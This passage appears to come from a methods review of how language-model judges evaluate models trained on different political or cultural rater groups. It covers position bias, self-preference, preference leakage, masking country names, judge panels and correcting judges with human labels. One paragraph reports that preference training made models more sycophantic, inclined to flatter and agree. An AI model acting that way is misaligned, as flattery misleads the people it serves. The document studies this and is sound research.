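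GPT-4o did much better for all participants taken together. In both versions, the strengths it assigned to the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with the strengths people assigned. Its errors about individuals had mostly averaged out, as errors do when they fall in both directions. However, a high correlation over four models is easy to achieve when two of them are clearly better than the others.

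The only disagreement about the order was over the two best models. When GPT-4o read people's conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. People preferred the personalised model, but only by 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, and their final rankings showed no significant difference between the two. The reversal may be chance and is not evidence of a cultural or political leaning. It does show that a judge can reproduce people's overall ranking almost perfectly and still be unreliable about two close models, such as copies trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings.

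Randomising the order of the models kept position bias from favouring any one of them, but could not correct the individual judgments that the bias had distorted. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was about six times as likely to rank the first model best as it was the last. This bias would add a lot of noise to a study that used each simulated person's judgment separately, for instance to compare small groups.

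The subjects also differed. Real participants raised abortion, immigration to Britain and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, while GPT-4o's simulated conversations tended to cover milder subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. Models trained by different rater groups will probably differ most on the contested subjects, so an evaluation built on simulated conversations could find two models nearly the same simply because the conversations never covered anything their raters disagreed about.

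Kirk and colleagues used another judge, GPT-5.4, to score how the models behaved. By its scores, preference training had made them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree (by 0.50 on a 10-point scale), and more inclined to act as a friend (by 0.63). When they ran the judge again, its scores were highly consistent, with correlations above 0.88. Like Sana and colleagues' five rankings, this shows that the judge repeats itself, but not whose standard it applies. Deference that seems excessive in one culture may be ordinary politeness in another.

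### Training by party and by culture

One way to avoid needing a judge is to train models whose answers need no interpretation. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls. The model must begin each answer with one of the poll's options. Simulated users then rank the answers by how popular each option is with their party. One version of the model learns from a group that is 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from a group with the proportions reversed.

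Because each answer names an option, a researcher can count how often each trained model chooses the options that Democrats or Republicans prefer. The drawback is that choosing a poll option is very different from advising someone about her marriage. The simulated users are also more uniform than real voters. If 55% of Democrats favour one option and 45% favour another, every simulated Democrat ranks the first above the second. Models trained on this feedback may therefore differ more than models trained on feedback from real Democrats and Republicans.

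In *CARE* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated open-ended answers from nine language models on how well the answers fitted their culture's expectations. The researchers used these ratings to train models with DPO and set aside 150 test questions for each culture.

Only two Chinese speakers, two Arabic speakers and five Japanese speakers prepared the data. With so few people, a copy may learn individual tastes rather than cultural expectations, and a judge that scored it lower might be reacting to either. Four other Chinese speakers rated answers as a check on the first two. If they rated enough answers, researchers could train a second Chinese copy on their ratings alone. If the two Chinese copies differed as much as the Chinese and Japanese copies do, culture would be a poor explanation for the judge's preference between the Chinese and Japanese copies.

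## What changes when the judge is replaced, blinded or corrected

Training new copies of a model is expensive, so a researcher who suspects that a result was due to the judge's leaning will usually change the judging first. Most tests of such changes used models that had not been trained on different groups' ratings, but the same changes can be made when comparing models that were.

### Scoring the same answers with a second judge

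The simplest check is to have another model score the same answers. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Culture Within* after training three models on the social norms of 67 countries, such as the Thai norm that people generally avoid criticising others directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote example answers that followed the norms, and the researchers trained each model to imitate them, so the models learned from these answers rather than from people's ratings. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, then labelled new answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the documented norm.

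The table gives the share of answers that each judge called aligned when the prompt named the country but not the norm.

| Model | Gemma judge, before and after training | Gain | Qwen judge, before and after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5%, 69.7% | 11.2 points | 58.6%, 71.1% | 12.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4%, 73.1% | 7.7 points | 62.4%, 74.6% | 12.2 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.7%, 77.3% | 2.6 points | 72.8%, 79.2% | 6.4 points |

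Every model improved under both judges, but the size of the gain depended on the judge. The Gemma model's two gains differed by 4.5 points, almost as much as the 4.9-point gap in emotional awareness that Ali and colleagues found between the copies trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings.

Self-preference could explain the Gemma row, because training on DeepSeek's answers makes a Gemma model write less like a Gemma judge. It does not explain the Qwen row, where the Qwen judge scored the untrained Qwen model lower than the Gemma judge did. The Qwen judge scored all three trained models higher than the Gemma judge did, so it may score the kind of answer DeepSeek writes more leniently.

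Replacing the Gemma judge with a Qwen judge also changed the winner from the Gemma model to the Llama model in three of Arif and colleagues' eight comparisons of the two untrained models. The comparisons covered four kinds of prompt, each for countries in the training data and countries outside it. The largest reversal was from a Gemma lead of 2.5 points to a Llama lead of 0.8. Leads this small could be chance, but copies of one model trained on two groups' ratings may also differ by only a few points.

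Comparing two judges does not reveal errors that both make. Across the main evaluation, the two judges agreed on whether an answer was aligned 94.4% of the time. Three human annotators labelled a sample of 65 answers and agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. Both judges were stricter than the annotators, as about 49% of each judge's labels were "aligned", compared with 59% of the annotators' labels.

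In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge in a test of political even-handedness. Seven open-weight models analysed two versions of invented incidents, such as the bombing of an apartment building, with the attacking and attacked countries swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 read both analyses and scored from 0 to 15 how unequally they treated the two countries. By its scores, all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones.

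When GLM-4.7 then scored the same analyses, the scores changed much more than the comparisons between models. Its averages for the countries in conflict or tension were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's, a large shift given that Claude's ranged only from 2.9 to 5.0. If 4 were the highest acceptable score, three of the seven models would pass with Claude as the judge and none with GLM-4.7. But the models' order was nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.93), and 19 of the study's 21 statistical comparisons led to the same conclusion.

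Abboud and colleagues could also check their main finding without a judge. In one task, the models rated the severity of the incident from 1 to 10, so the researchers could compare the two ratings directly and a judge's leaning could not affect the result. The ratings differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.22 points for the others, and the difference was in the same direction for all seven models.

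### A new judge has new relationships to the models

None of the seven models was closely related to Claude or GLM-4.7, so self-preference could not easily distort the comparison. Many judge replacements lack this safeguard. When a researcher swaps a Llama judge for a Gemma judge and the winner changes, the cause may be a difference in leanings or one judge's preference for a model that resembles it.

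Models from different developers can also share that resemblance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judges marked answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B).

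The researchers measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, beyond what their accuracy would predict. After they controlled for accuracy, a model's similarity to the judge still correlated with the score the judge gave it, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A strong judge from a different developer may therefore be less independent of the models it scores than it appears.

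A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies. They use "preference leakage" to mean a judge's tendency to favour a copy trained on the judge's own answers or a related model's.

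Their leakage score compares two judges, each of which taught one of the copies. Suppose each student has a win rate of 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge. Its average is 50%, and its teacher's figure is 10 points higher, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table averages the scores over two public sets of test questions.

| The two teachers, who also judge | Copies of Mistral 7B | Copies of Qwen 2.5 14B |
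|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row measure only how far the biases of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 differ, as with the two judges in the earlier arithmetic. Both models could still be biased, because the score is zero whenever two judges give the same win rates, even if both favour the same copy for a bad reason.

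Li and colleagues found that leakage particularly affected subjective questions, where rater groups are most likely to disagree. Much of the leakage should cancel out when both copies learned from ratings of one model's answers, as in Ali and colleagues' study, but it may not when several models wrote the answers. In *CARE*, native speakers rated answers from nine models. If Japanese speakers preferred one developer's answers more often than Chinese speakers did, the Japanese copy would learn that developer's style. A judge from the same developer might then favour that copy for reasons unrelated to Japanese culture.

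### Hiding the labels

Blinding, or hiding information from the judge, is easier than finding an unrelated judge. Germani and Spitale had shown that a stated nationality can change how much a model agrees with a text, and Abboud and colleagues tested whether country names had a similar effect on their judges. In 1,050 pairs of analyses, they replaced the country names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removed other clues, such as capitals and leaders. When they replaced only the names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in about 44% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Removing the other clues as well reduced this to about 10%.

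Masking hardly changed the average score. Claude's average fell by 0.25 points out of 15 for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries, whose names contain no information about the real world. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same.

The effect was larger on the judge's view of which country the analyses favoured. The table gives the share that favoured each country among pairs in which Claude found a clear direction.

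| Country | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

Hiding the names brought the shares closer to 50% for 11 of 24 countries. The average score could stay almost the same because it measures how unequal the treatment is, regardless of which country benefits. Abboud and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had been applying its own views of these countries or using relevant knowledge that the masking removed. The shares also come from small samples. Even so, the purpose of comparing rater groups is to find out which side wins, so relying on an average that ignores direction would be a mistake.

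Blinding also has a more basic limit, because a researcher can remove a country's name without changing the legal analysis but cannot remove the values from an answer without changing the answer itself. In the example of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage, the researcher can hide the fact that answer A came from a model trained on liberals' ratings, but the advice that the decision is hers remains in the text. If the judge favours independence, it can score answer A higher without any information about the raters. Blinding therefore removes the effect of the label but not the λd term in the earlier formula, which represents the judge's reaction to the text.

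Rewriting both answers in the same style and at the same length would remove some other cues. But if the rewrite also softened the advice, it would erase part of what the model had learned from the raters.

Abboud and colleagues also asked two master's students to score 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The students saw the countries' names, so their scores test the judges' accuracy, not the effect of hiding the names. The researchers picked 25 of the pairs at random and the other 25 because the two judges disagreed most about them. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

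| | All 50 pairs | The 25 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the students | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the students | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On the random pairs, both judges agreed with the students fairly well, although Claude's 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.81. On the pairs where the judges disagreed, Claude's agreement with the students fell to 0.24, while the students still agreed with each other at 0.67. People could evidently settle many cases that the judges could not. However, the reference group was only two students of language technology. An Iranian and an Israeli might have agreed less about whether an analysis treats Iran and Israel equally.

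### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers also use language-model judges to test for political bias. Abboud and colleagues used a judge, following OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025). Anthropic's test also used matched pairs of prompts. Abboud and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind often overlook subtle differences in language, argument and the standards that a model applies to each side.

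A good result is hard to interpret when a developer's own model does the grading. Self-preference could raise the score, and a model that shares the political leaning of the answers might rate them as balanced. Regrading the answers with another developer's model would help with self-preference but would do less about a shared leaning, because the questionnaire studies suggest that models from many developers lean the same way. Finding a shared leaning would require supporters of different parties to grade the same answers and the developer to report each party's grades separately.

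### Why a panel can agree and still be wrong

Averaging across judges removes their leanings only if the leanings cancel out, which is less likely when judges are chosen because they agree with each other. If three judges' leanings add 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 to the log-odds that model A wins, the leanings average to zero and the panel is fair. If they add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the panel favours A by 0.4, yet its judges agree more closely than those on the fair panel.

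Panels work better against self-preference, because each judge favours a different model. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten chat models judged their own and one another's answers. On one set of questions, the models' scores for their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' scores to 90% above them. On a separate set of 100 prompts, each judge's scores for the ten models had an average correlation of 0.65 with human judgments. Averaging the ten judges' scores raised the correlation to 0.89.

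They also trained a small neural network, without human labels, to adjust each judge's scores towards the panel's average. One of its inputs was how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt.

| | Spread between judges' scores | Average correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 194 points | 0.65 |
| Full adjustment | 71 points | 0.81 |
| Adjustment without the judge's own answer | 66 points | 0.51 |

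The version without the judge's own answer produced the most agreement between judges and the least agreement with people, which Zhang and colleagues call a "false consensus". Even with the full adjustment, individual judges matched the human judgments less closely than a plain average of the panel did. These correlations cover only ten models, and the human-labelled data was prepared by the annotation team at ZhipuAI, which develops three of the ten judges. The correlations therefore measure agreement with those annotators, who may have preferences of their own.

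Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, pulling the others towards the average may reinforce it. High agreement could therefore reflect either accuracy or a shared leaning, as with the three judges in *PoliticsBench*, whose agreement was 0.84 to 0.91.

A researcher who has measured each judge's leaning with matched pairs could weight the judges so that their leanings cancel. If one judge leans towards A by 0.4 and another leans towards B by 0.1, giving the second four times the weight makes the weighted average leaning zero. This requires at least one judge on each side, which may be hard to find if most models lean the same way. The researcher would also have to measure the leanings again for each subject.

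### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that can use a small set of human choices to correct a judge's average error, even when every available judge leans the same way. In an invented example, a judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A on 60% of them.

1. The researcher draws another 400 prompts at random from the same source, and both the judge and people choose between the two models' answers.
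2. The judge prefers A on 240 of the 400 (60%), and people prefer A on 200 (50%).
3. The judge has therefore overstated A's win rate by 10 points on these prompts.
4. The researcher subtracts 10 points from the result on the 10,000 prompts, which gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

In general:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled set)

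The 400 human choices alone would have given 50%. The judge can make the result more precise, and how much depends on how often it agrees with people. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the corrected win rate when the judge's overall error is 10 points in every case.

| Prompts on which the judge and people disagree | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 40 of 400 | ±3.1 points |
| 80 of 400 | ±4.4 points |
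| 120 of 400 | ±5.4 points |
| Human choices alone, without the judge | ±4.9 points |

If the judge disagrees with people on 40 of the 400 pairs, the corrected result is about as precise as one from 1,000 human choices without a judge. If it disagrees on 120, the judge adds more noise than information. That much disagreement may be typical when comparing copies trained on different groups' ratings. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of closely matched pairs, which would mean 120 disagreements in 400. A version of the method that gives the judge's verdicts less weight avoids the loss of precision, but it gains little with a judge this noisy.

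The labelled prompts must also be representative. If Abboud and colleagues had estimated Claude's error only from the 25 pairs on which the judges disagreed most, their estimate would have been misleading for all the other pairs.

The correction moves the result towards the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. Suppose model A was trained on liberals' ratings and model B on conservatives', and the judge again prefers A 60% of the time on both sets of prompts.

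| People who label the 400 prompts | Share who prefer A | Correction | Corrected win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 58% | −2 points | 58% |
| Conservatives | 43% | −17 points | 43% |
| Four liberals for every conservative | 55% | −5 points | 55% |

Each corrected figure is right for the people who supplied the labels. The judge's leaning no longer affects the result, but whether A wins now depends on which labellers the researcher chooses. Researchers who recruit labellers from a website without checking their politics make this choice unknowingly.

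### Having each group score every model

A crossed design makes this choice visible. Evaluators from every rater group score the models trained on every group's ratings, and the researcher reports the scores from each group of evaluators separately. The next two tables show invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first case, each group prefers the model trained on its own side's ratings.

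| | Model trained on liberals' ratings | Model trained on conservatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal evaluators | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Conservative evaluators | 3.8 | 4.2 |

In the second case, both groups prefer the same model.

| | Model trained on liberals' ratings | Model trained on conservatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal evaluators | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Conservative evaluators | 4.4 | 4.0 |

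Suppose a judge gives 4.0 to the model trained on liberals' ratings and 3.6 to the model trained on conservatives' ratings. Those scores could reflect the judge's liberal leaning or a preference that both groups share. They would be identical either way, so no analysis of them could show which explanation is right.

The useful comparison is within each row. Conservatives in the second table rate both models higher than liberals do, but this difference cancels when we subtract one model's rating from the other's. The liberals' model leads by 0.4 in both rows. In the first table, it leads by 0.4 among liberals and trails by 0.4 among conservatives. The average of the two leads estimates how much better the liberals' model is for both groups together, which is 0 in the first table and 0.4 in the second. The difference between the leads, 0.8 in the first table and 0 in the second, measures how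 far the groups disagree. Real results would probably show both an overall lead and some disagreement.

In the first case, more data would not show which model is better, because that depends on how much weight each group should have. Choosing those weights is a political or ethical decision.

Neither Ali and colleagues nor Sana and colleagues ran a crossed design. Kirk and colleagues came closest, because their participants ranked the models themselves, but they did not compare demographic groups. Telling a judge to answer as a liberal or a conservative is a poor substitute for using real evaluators, because such instructions did not reliably bring judges closer to the named groups.

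The evaluators should be new members of each group, not the people whose ratings trained the models. Otherwise, a model may do well because it learned those individuals' tastes. If 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives prefer the liberals' model, a study needs about 390 independent comparisons from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten comparisons from each of 39 people would provide less information, because one person's choices tend to be similar.
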